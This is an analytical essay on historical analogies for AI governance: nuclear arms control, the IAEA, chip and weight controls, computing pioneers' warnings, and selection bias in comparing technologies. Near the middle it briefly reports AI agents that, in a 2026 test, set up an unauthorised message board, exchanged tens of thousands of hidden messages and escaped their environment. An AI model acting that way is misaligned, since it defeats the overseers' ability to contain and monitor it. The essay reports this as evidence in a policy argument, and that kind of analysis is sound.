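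The history supports Ord's claim about leaks better than his claim about time. Soviet intelligence had a description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build one because its engineers had to find uranium and build reactors. Historians usually credit the spies with saving it a year or two. An AI company with a four-year lead could do a lot of safety work. Ord's argument therefore depends on how long a rival takes to turn a stolen idea into a working AI system, which we can't learn from nuclear history. Someone who steals a finished model and already has the chips to run it may be able to use it almost immediately.

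### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international authority control of the world's uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed. Some people conclude that international control of AI must fail too, while others are encouraged that a great power made such an offer at all. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's 2021 study gives the second group some support. According to Hatz, they describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when proposals that would normally look naive were taken seriously.

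Neither lesson follows until somebody explains the refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (also in Hatz's review) conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. At least three explanations deserve a test:

| Explanation | Hoop test | What would be a smoking gun | Lesson for AI if true |
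|---|---|---|---|
| The terms favoured the United States | Soviet diplomats objected to those terms: passes | Soviet papers accepting full inspection if America disarmed first | Offer rivals fairer terms |
| Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms | Soviet bomb work continued during the talks: passes | An order, given before the plan appeared, to refuse any real control | Do not rely on a deal with a rival who is set on building |
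| Washington would not give up its bombs | American bomb work continued during the talks: passes | Papers showing that officials chose terms they expected Moscow to refuse | Judge an offer by what the proposer gives up, and when |

All three pass, so writers can find support for whichever they prefer. Baruch's terms let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working, and they removed the veto over punishing violators. Five days after Baruch presented them, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that all countries ban and destroy the bombs first. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before he could have read Baruch's terms. Either a frightened government or an ambitious one would have done this, so we can't tell from the date which his was.

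Gromyko's counterproposal is more revealing. A government whose only objection was America's head start could have asked for immediate disarmament with strict international inspection, but Gromyko left enforcement largely to each country's own laws. A year later the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections, though it still refused international ownership of nuclear plants. These positions count somewhat against the first explanation and in favour of the second. There is also evidence for the third. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm, and the navy set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that month.

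It helps a little to ask what would have happened if Roosevelt and Churchill had told Stalin about the bomb before using it, as the physicist Niels Bohr urged them to do in 1944. They could have done this, but Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. Telling him might have shown good faith, but it would have given him little information, and his scientists would have gone on working.

The most likely account combines all three explanations. Each government wanted the other to give something up first, and neither would have trusted the result. The plan's failure doesn't show that international control must fail, since this was one plan in a year of unusual distrust, and states later accepted limits. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.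 The episode shows only that officials were willing to discuss full control, not that it could have succeeded.

### What the IAEA did

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and sends inspectors to check that those countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the agency as an example for AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

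The usual evidence that the IAEA succeeded is that only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within a decade. But his forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the IAEA. He may have been too pessimistic, and other factors may have kept the number down.

Inspectors played a small part in most of the cases that the *Foreign Affairs* essay reviews. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure and with American promises of protection. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too costly. Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded.

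Critics' historical claims also need checking. The essay, at least in Minval's translation, says Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded a secret programme. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but uncovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

That failure and a later success show what the IAEA could and could not do. In 1992 its inspectors took samples in North Korea and correctly concluded that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors could catch a false declaration about a site they were allowed to enter, but they could miss a site nobody had told them about, and stopping a country that cheated was up to other governments. Hatz finds that this weakness in enforcement is among the most common objections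 to an "IAEA for AI", along with the speed of AI development and the leading role of private companies.

Another common objection is that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The *Foreign Affairs* essay also raises it, adding that recent escapes of AI models from test environments have done too little damage to create lasting pressure. This is probably true of AI, but Hiroshima did not quickly produce a control system. Baruch's plan was the first attempt, the IAEA was founded twelve years after the bombing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

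Even willing governments can agree only on what they can check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their dispute was about how many inspections a year each side would allow on its own soil. The Americans wanted about seven, and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not tests underground.

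### Fissile material, chips and model weights

Nuclear inspectors have something to count. Fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, is heavy, radioactive and hard to make. People who want similar controls for AI usually propose to track advanced chips, because developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. A trained model itself is a file of numbers called weights. The three things differ in ways that matter to an inspector:

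| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new supplies come from | Reactors and enrichment plants | A handful of factories | Training, or copying the file |
| What an inspector can look for | Radiation, and missing kilograms | Sales records and large data centres | Very little, once a copy has left |
| Can the owner take it back? | Yes, if the owner can find it | Yes, if the owner can find it | No, once strangers have copies |
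| Who usually holds it | States, or firms that states license | Companies | Companies, and anyone who downloads a released model |

Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison fails for chips. They accept that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. They argue that a nuclear-style regime is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Some proposed alternatives to the nuclear model face the same difficulty. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reject traditional arms control for AI that matches human ability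 in all areas, but their alternatives include an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

The nuclear half of Horowitz and Kahn's argument is weaker. They describe plutonium and enriched uranium as specialised minerals that are not widely available, but plutonium comes almost entirely from reactors, and uranium ore is fairly common. The bottleneck is the rare and expensive industrial plant needed to turn ore into bomb material, much as factories are the bottleneck for chips. Chip smuggling isn't decisive either, because people also evaded nuclear controls. The question is how much imperfect controls delay people.

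An American mistake from 1945 supports their case better than the contrast with minerals does. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the United States and Britain could buy up most of the world's good uranium ore. Partly for that reason, he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Soviet prospectors and miners found enough ore in central Asia and eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union built one in four years. Anyone who expects chip controls to hold for decades should explain why they would last longer than the attempt to control uranium did.

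The difference is much larger for weights. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Gibbons quotes a similar line from the *Foreign Affairs* article: "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

Custody differs for commercial reasons as well. The American military's standard for its warheads is "surety", which means that they stay safe, secure and under positive control. War on the Rocks contrasts this with AI companies, whose business depends on rapid and wide distribution. These companies do sometimes limit access, as when Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos 5 model only to trusted users so that they could patch security weaknesses. But custody of an AI agent can also fail from the inside,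 because an agent, unlike a warhead, can act to escape. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found their own way out of the test environment.

### Whether the differences defeat the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They also argue that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. Critics who list such differences usually conclude that the nuclear analogy should be dropped.

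Hatz's 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. She disagrees with the critics because a difference can itself be instructive, as in the warnings that depend on a condition AI lacks. Sastry and colleagues used uranium in this way. They borrowed the idea of controlling a physical input, then used the differences between chips and uranium to identify where their scheme might fail.

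The reply is sound but limited, and her sample favours it. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to say something about AI governance, and excluded those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so thoroughgoing sceptics were less likely to be included. The reply also doesn't address Horowitz and Kahn's complaint that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" takes away from more practical work, such as adapting the bodies that already oversee medicines, civil aviation and telecommunications. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, similarly prioritise domestic AI governance over international frameworks. Whether aviation or medicine is a better comparison is a separate question, and those histories would need the same checks.

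### Design choices that survive the check

After these checks, the nuclear example still supports starting safety work early, but not copying the IAEA in full or relying on keeping the science secret. The case for starting early needs only the premise that a lead may turn out shorter than its holder expects, as happened to Groves. If that premise is wrong, developers will have done some work early that they could have done later with better information.

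Treating the release of model weights as irreversible is also still justified, though not by the comparison with nuclear weapons. A company cannot recall weights that others have copied, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. It should therefore finish its tests before it publishes the weights, start with limited access where it can, and guard unreleased weights against theft.

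The case for chip controls still holds in a weaker form, as a way to gain time. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up, and that the policy question is what to do with it. Policymakers who write such a rule should state in it what they want to get done in that time and when they will check whether competitors have caught up.

Gibbons also draws a lesson from the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which she compares with company heads' power to release a model. She wants institutional guardrails on those decisions. The president at least faces impeachment, and officers may refuse an illegal order, while executives answer mainly to investors. Requiring a second person's approval for a release may well be wise, but nuclear history is weak evidence for it. Some nuclear states require more than one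 person to agree to a launch and others do not, and nobody has ordered one under either arrangement since 1945.

The test ban and the Baruch Plan both suggest that negotiators of agreements between countries should begin with things that each side can verify. For AI, that probably means chips and large data centres before any promise about software. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks that focusing on hardware could reduce verification to a problem like those nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that people develop the methods in advance. The parties should also exchange concessions in stages, so that neither has to disarm first. If they set up inspectors, they need to settle beforehand who will act on a bad report, because North Korea still carried out its first test fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

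## Weighing what computing pioneers observed, argued and predicted

Szilard's letter is one of many old warnings that people quote in arguments about AI, but most of the others come from the people who built and programmed the first computers. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to society, gives a typical list: Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek wrote about the danger in fiction, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned of it as scientists, and I. J. Good added that machines might improve themselves until people lost control. The list is a fair summary of who said something first, but it is much less useful as evidence because it mixes different kinds of statement.

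A pioneer can leave an observation, an argument or a forecast. The reliability of an observation depends on the conditions in which the pioneer made it. Readers can check an argument step by step without knowing who wrote it, and they can compare a dated forecast with what had happened by that date. Wiener's best-known paper contains all three in four pages, so a quotation from it could be any of them.

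### What Weizenbaum saw

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence back into a question or a request to say more. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program, even though she had watched him work on it for months. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

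Weizenbaum's claim that users were deluded is his interpretation of the incidents he observed. His secretary may have felt that the program understood her, or she may just have wanted privacy, as she would when writing in a diary. Weizenbaum also didn't count how many people tried ELIZA and were unimpressed. His account supports a more modest claim, that some people will confide in a program even when they know how simple it is. Better technology can't make that claim out of date, because it is about how simple a program can be and still have people confide in it.

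Later research provides data that Weizenbaum lacked. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A related study of ordinary ChatGPT traffic found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation, so Weizenbaum's secretary may not have been typical.

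Modern chatbots answer sensibly and can remember earlier conversations, so attachment to them is less surprising than attachment to ELIZA. The old observation is still useful to a designer who plans to rely on a notice saying "you are talking to a machine", because the secretary became attached to ELIZA even though she knew it was a machine.

Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, uses the records of a 1972 conference on Lake Como to dispute the common account of Weizenbaum as the one AI researcher who saw the dangers. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department in Edinburgh, organised the conference and put a paper by Weizenbaum on the reading list. The ten participants discussed "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", aids for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. Powell also shows that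 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", attended, although one history of the field says he refused to.

Weizenbaum's colleagues had therefore thought about the risks, though they did little about them. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the group did not commit to further work. Powell considers this excuse disingenuous and attributes it partly to worries about funding. The story that Weizenbaum dissented alone makes him look braver, but it leaves out the useful evidence that people with strong reasons to defend the field listed many of the same dangers.

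### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. His argument has five steps:

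1. **Machines can learn to do things their makers did not foresee.** His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and changed how much weight it gave to things like the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It soon beat the man who wrote it.
2. **Understanding may come too late.** People may be able to work out in the end why a machine did something, but the machine may have finished long before they do. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react.
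3. **An off switch is not enough.** People also need to know when to use it. Wiener's comparison was with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand, because his body does not tell him what position it is in.
4. **The goal people give a machine may differ from what they want.** A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game could win on points and lose the country.
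5. **So people who cannot step in in time must get the goal right beforehand.** They should be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Only the first step rests on something that had happened. Wiener made up the bottle factory and the war game, and took his other examples from stories such as the sorcerer's apprentice. These examples explain the fourth step but don't make it more probable. The fourth step is still plausible, because instructions written for a stranger leave a lot out.

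Wiener's conclusion is also conditional, though people who quote it often leave out the condition. He was writing about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interrupt. Besides stating the goal better, a designer can slow the machine down or make its actions reversible. If the factory owner checks his warehouse every Friday, for example, he loses at most a week's bottles.

Wiener also used a historical analogy. Slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. This argument is much weaker than the one about the bottle factory. It depends on the slaves having wishes of their own, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have any, whereas the factory could ruin its owner without them.

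Wiener warned against carrying old assumptions over to new machines. He pointed out that Butler's machines had supplied only power, but those of 1960 could do some thinking and communicating. The same caution applies to using his paper today. The checkers program had a fixed list of factors and one measure of success, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If someone asked a language model to run a bottle factory, it would probably ask how many bottles the owner could sell. It may still pursue a badly chosen goal in other circumstances, but only experiments on current systems can show how often.

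### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, thought Wiener had misunderstood it. He published a refutation in *Science* that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified.

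Samuel and Wiener agreed about the facts. Samuel (1959) had reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to play better than its author. He put the time at 8 or 10 hours of play, while Wiener said 10 to 20. Samuel had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors, without telling it how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad.

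Wiener and Samuel disagreed about the meaning of "put in". If it includes everything that a learning procedure later produces, Samuel was right, but his point isn't reassuring, because a programmer can put in a procedure without knowing what will come out. If it means only what the programmer foresaw, Samuel's own program was a counterexample. His claim that machines have no will is a good objection to Wiener's analogy with slavery, but it doesn't answer the bottle factory example, where the owner's instruction causes the trouble.

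In an interview with *Fortune*, Samuel gave another reason for confidence. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he believed that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are. They would therefore stay in charge, because their control would grow with their understanding. Later programs count against this. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Its designers understood how it learned but could not have taught it the moves it played.

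Samuel allowed one exception, which was that someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, perhaps from networks that strengthened their connections when they got things right, and it might act independently. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Language models are not copies of the brain, but they do run on networks that learn by adjusting their connections, so his reassurance applies less well to them than to the programs of his day.

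In 1981 Samuel returned to the dispute in draft comments on an article Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had been complacent at the time because he believed computers would always be far inferior to the brain. In Samuel's view, Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and died too soon to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

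The charge of complacency is fair. In 1952 Wiener said no time was in sight when machines would translate languages or turn speech into writing without human help, and they now do both. But his change of mind doesn't count against him, because a program that beat its own author was a good reason to reconsider. Samuel also had doubts. In another draft, he wrote that the latest chips would have greatly increased Wiener's fears, and he told the editor that he had found it very hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

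Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and had not caused the disasters Wiener described. But Wiener's warning was about machines that learn, and hardly any existed, so two decades without those disasters could not test it. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) told an audience of AI researchers that learning was "still not noticable in AI systems".

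### How the forecasts turned out

Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He gave no date, so nobody can score this as a forecast. According to Burck, Herbert Simon, who supervised the drawing program in Parnas's story, made a more specific prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He still stood by it with three years to go.

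| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer will pass for human with about 30 per cent of questioners after five minutes | About 2000 | Language models did better than this in tests published in 2024 and 2025 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will discover an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably in 1996, and certainly by 2026 |
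| Wiener's friends, 1959 | A computer will play master chess | 1969 to 1984 | A program reached master level in 1983 |
| Samuel, 1964 | People will be able to converse freely with computers | 1984 | Around 2022 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1964 | A computer may manage a reasonable conversation | 1974 | Around 2022 |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than anyone at every intellectual activity, will probably exist | 2000 | It did not |
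| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | They could not, and still cannot |

Most of these forecasts were decades too early. The forecast that computers would play master-level chess was right, though its range was fifteen years. Wiener declined to make his own chess forecast because he was no chess expert. Minsky protected his forecast by making it depend on effort. He said a conversational computer might take five years if researchers worked hard and might never arrive if they loafed.

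Judging a forecast also requires getting its date right. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) dates Simon's prediction about all human work to 1956, but the usual source is his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. This mistake makes the prediction appear to have failed nine years earlier than it did.

In his 1983 talk, Samuel reviewed the forecasts he had made in 1964. He had expected computers to become a hundred to a thousand times faster, small personal machines to draw on central databases as well as work on their own, and accounting to be done entirely by computer. Most of this had come true. But he admitted that he had "completely missed the mark" on AI, because he had expected the problems of learning and conversation to be solved within twenty years. He now argued that computers would not converse properly until researchers treated language as something to be learned, as a child learns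 it. Language models have since proved him right by learning language from text.

These results suggest discounting any AI timetable from the 1950s and 1960s, whether or not its author worried about the machines. They don't show that AI forecasts always predict progress too soon. In 2016, a program beat one of the world's best Go players about ten years earlier than many experts had expected. The famous forecasts are also not a fair sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones.

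The reasoning behind a prediction may also be sound even if its date was wrong. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better one, causing an "intelligence explosion". His mistake about 2000 is not evidence against this argument. The argument is weakest in its claim of an explosion, which requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough. Progress might instead slow down for lack of computing power or because experiments take time.

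### Quoting only what looks good now

Wiener also made a prediction that admirers of his warnings mention less often. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, described in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he foresaw factories without employees and "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". By 1963 he thought this was coming true, writing in *God and Golem, Inc* that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". Yet American unemployment fell to about 3.5 per cent by 1969, while computers were spreading fast. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

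A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, picks out the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice because they overlap with the forum's worries about AI. A reader who saw only those passages would overestimate how well Wiener predicted the future. Another post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, covers his less accurate predictions.

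Sceptics also use the record selectively. Pessimists Archive says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is a reasonable verdict on mass unemployment, but it treats his conditional argument about fast learning machines as a forecast with a deadline. Its quotation from Samuel's refutation stops just before he allows for malfunctions. Today in Science History includes the allowance for malfunctions but omits the words "Wiener to the contrary", so readers can't tell that Samuel was answering someone.

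A headline can change how readers understand an article. When *Fortune* reissued Burck's 1964 feature, it ran an essay by Kahn (2024) titled *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*. The feature does report such warnings, including one that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. But Burck called them "a one-sided case" based on supposition rather than experience, though he thought their point was valid.

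People quote Good's 1965 paper for the intelligence explosion and for its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. But Good opens the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone who cites Good as an advocate of caution should mention this and explain why his argument supports a conclusion he did not draw at the time.

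The best protection is to write down everything a pioneer said on the subject before looking at how it turned out. For Wiener, the list would include his view in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, that the danger was real but "essentially intellectual laziness". That view fits the factory owner who never checks his warehouse better than it fits a revolt of the machines.

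### Whether the witnesses are independent

The similar warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good may not be independent. Good had worked as Turing's assistant at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, and both Turing's 1951 lecture and Wiener's 1960 paper refer to Butler, who in the nineteenth century had imagined machines taking over. Michie was also at Bletchley. Powell describes Good as Michie's "best friend" there, and Michie chose Good's paper as reading for the Lake Como conference.

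Several warnings are stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that a pioneer is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. Three independent warnings would raise the chance to 75 per cent. If the second and third pioneers merely repeated the first, all three warnings would raise it to only 25 per cent. The warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good probably fall between these two cases, because each man could spot a mistake in what he had read or heard.

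Wiener's evidence was Samuel's program, so citing both men's accounts of it as two cases of a machine outplaying its maker would count one case twice. Samuel knew the program better than anyone and wanted to show that it was harmless, yet he accepted that it had learned to beat him. His account is therefore strong evidence that it did. But the two men agreed on that fact and still disagreed about whether such machines are dangerous, so the fact alone doesn't settle that question.

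### Whether it matters who said it

An argument can be sound whoever made it and whenever they made it. Wiener's bad forecast about jobs does not weaken his point about factory owners, and Samuel's position at IBM, which sold computers, does not weaken his reply. But anyone who defends a quotation from Wiener on these grounds also gives up the support of his famous name, because a sound argument should be just as convincing when an unknown engineer makes it.

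Fame is a poor guide to who was right, because there were famous pioneers on both sides. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had at least as much practical experience of learning machines as Wiener did. A reader who cannot follow the technical dispute may reasonably give some weight to expertise, but only to expertise in the question being disputed. Writing a program that learns makes someone an authority on how that program learned, but not on unemployment or on what a very different machine will do sixty years later.

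Who made a claim matters more for observations than for arguments, because readers have to trust the witness. It also matters for forecasts, if the forecaster has a long enough record to score. To use Wiener's argument, an AI company can leave out his name and ask whether its own agent acts faster than anyone can review its work, whether the agent's mistakes can be undone, and whether the people in charge would find out in time. It has to answer these questions with evidence about the agent and the people who run it.

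## Choosing which past technologies to compare

A set of accurate histories can still mislead if it leaves out the cases that point the other way. The famous forecasts of the computing pioneers were a poor sample for this reason. A list of past technologies can mislead in the same way when it is used as evidence of how dangerous AI will be, how fast it will spread or whether governments can control it.

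### How a list can settle the answer

The Brookings essay *History's message about regulating AI* opens with three fears about new technology that now look foolish. A sixteenth-century vicar thought printing would destroy the faith, an Ohio school board called the steam railway a device of Satan, and Baltimore clergy preached against the telegraph. The essay then argues that governments should regulate the effects of AI rather than react to broad fears about the technology. A writer could give the opposite impression by starting with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 on the harm done by asbestos dust, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Both were right, and governments took decades to act.

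This mistake is called selecting on the outcome. A list of old fears is evidence about fears in general only if whoever compiled it chose them without regard to how they turned out. Brookings also describes Victorian alarm at Charles Babbage's mechanical computer as overwrought, but nobody finished building the machine, so those fears were never tested.

The essay also leaves out cases that don't fit its claim that governments regulated only the effects of railways, such as rates and worker safety, and not the tracks and switches. A British law of 1889 let the government require interlocking, which prevents a signal from showing "clear" while the switches are set against the train. An American law of 1893 required air brakes and automatic couplers.

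A formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century shows how much the choice of cases can matter. If people begin with no idea of the success rate and then see k successes in n cases, the probability they should give to success in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so with no cases it gives 50 per cent.

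Suppose two people use Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), to estimate the chance that regulators will keep a new technology under control. One lists four past technologies and counts three successes, which gives 4/6, or 67 per cent. The other lists five and counts one success, which gives 2/7, or 29 per cent. Both may have described their cases accurately and calculated correctly. The rule assumes that the cases are a fair sample, and neither person can check that by doing arithmetic on their list.

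Survivorship bias is a form of the same bias in which the failures drop out of view before anyone starts collecting examples. People compare AI with electricity, railways and the internet because those spread almost everywhere. Airships and supersonic airliners also impressed people, but hardly anyone cites them now. Economists call electricity a "general-purpose technology", one that many industries adopt and build on, but they usually give a technology that name after it has spread. Anyone who predicts that AI will spread by comparing it with general-purpose technologies has therefore assumed part of the conclusion.

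Using a convenient dataset can introduce the bias by accident. One researcher who looked for patterns in how important technologies first appeared took many of the examples from an earlier project on discontinuities (sudden jumps ahead of the previous trend). A reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed more gradually, and that AI might too. The researcher agreed that this was basically right, but noted that some of the examples, including penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia, had not met the project's definition of a discontinuity. Such a sample can't show how often important technologies arrive in a jump, though it may still show what tends to happen after one.

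Even someone who collects cases impartially has to decide which ones are of the same kind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A language model is a piece of software, a consumer product, a general-purpose technology and, for some users, a weapon, and each class has a different record. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class that still has enough members to give a reliable frequency. For AI, the narrow classes are nearly empty, because no earlier machine could hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems.

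The wording of a question can also determine the comparison class without anyone noticing. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, contrast two ways of asking whether the United States would sign the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A forecaster could ask about that treaty alone, or about how often the country signs treaties that certainly harm its interests in return for uncertain benefits. The second question draws on a larger class, but its description of the treaty suggests the answer.

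### Electricity and "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reason from one of the most popular comparisons, the slow spread of electricity. They call a technology "normal" if people can adapt to it and control it with familiar institutions, however much it changes the world, a definition that includes both electricity and the internet.

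Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who merely replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This meant redesigning their buildings and retraining their workers, which took about forty years.

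Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI by separating methods (what a model can do), applications (the products companies build with it) and adoption (the changes people make to use those products). Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or insurers want proof. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

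They conclude that policymakers should prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which limits who may build or hold powerful models. They think such limits would be hard to enforce because so many people know how to build the models. They also worry that the limits would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect all of society.

The choice of electricity affects how long a delay to expect. The dates below are rough, and economists dispute some of them:

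| Past technology | Start of the count | Clear gains in productivity | Delay | Same delay after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines in Britain | Watt's first commercial engines, 1776 | After about 1850 | 75 years | Late 2090s |
| Electric motors in American factories | 1880s | 1920s | 40 years | Early 2060s |
| Computers in the United States | First commercial machines, 1951 | After 1995 | 45 years | Late 2060s |
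| Computers in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | After 1995 | 25 years | Late 2040s |

The last two rows cover the same technology from different starting points, and they differ by twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't need to pick electricity to support their claim that the effects will take decades, because all four rows support it. But the claim still depends on picking technologies that people had to reorganise their work around with little help from the technology itself.

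Critics have concentrated on that assumption. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points out that when machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and asks what they will do when machines replace that too. An AI agent might also do much of the planning for a company that wants to use AI agents, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, puts most weight on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They mention American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though its drawbacks are obvious.

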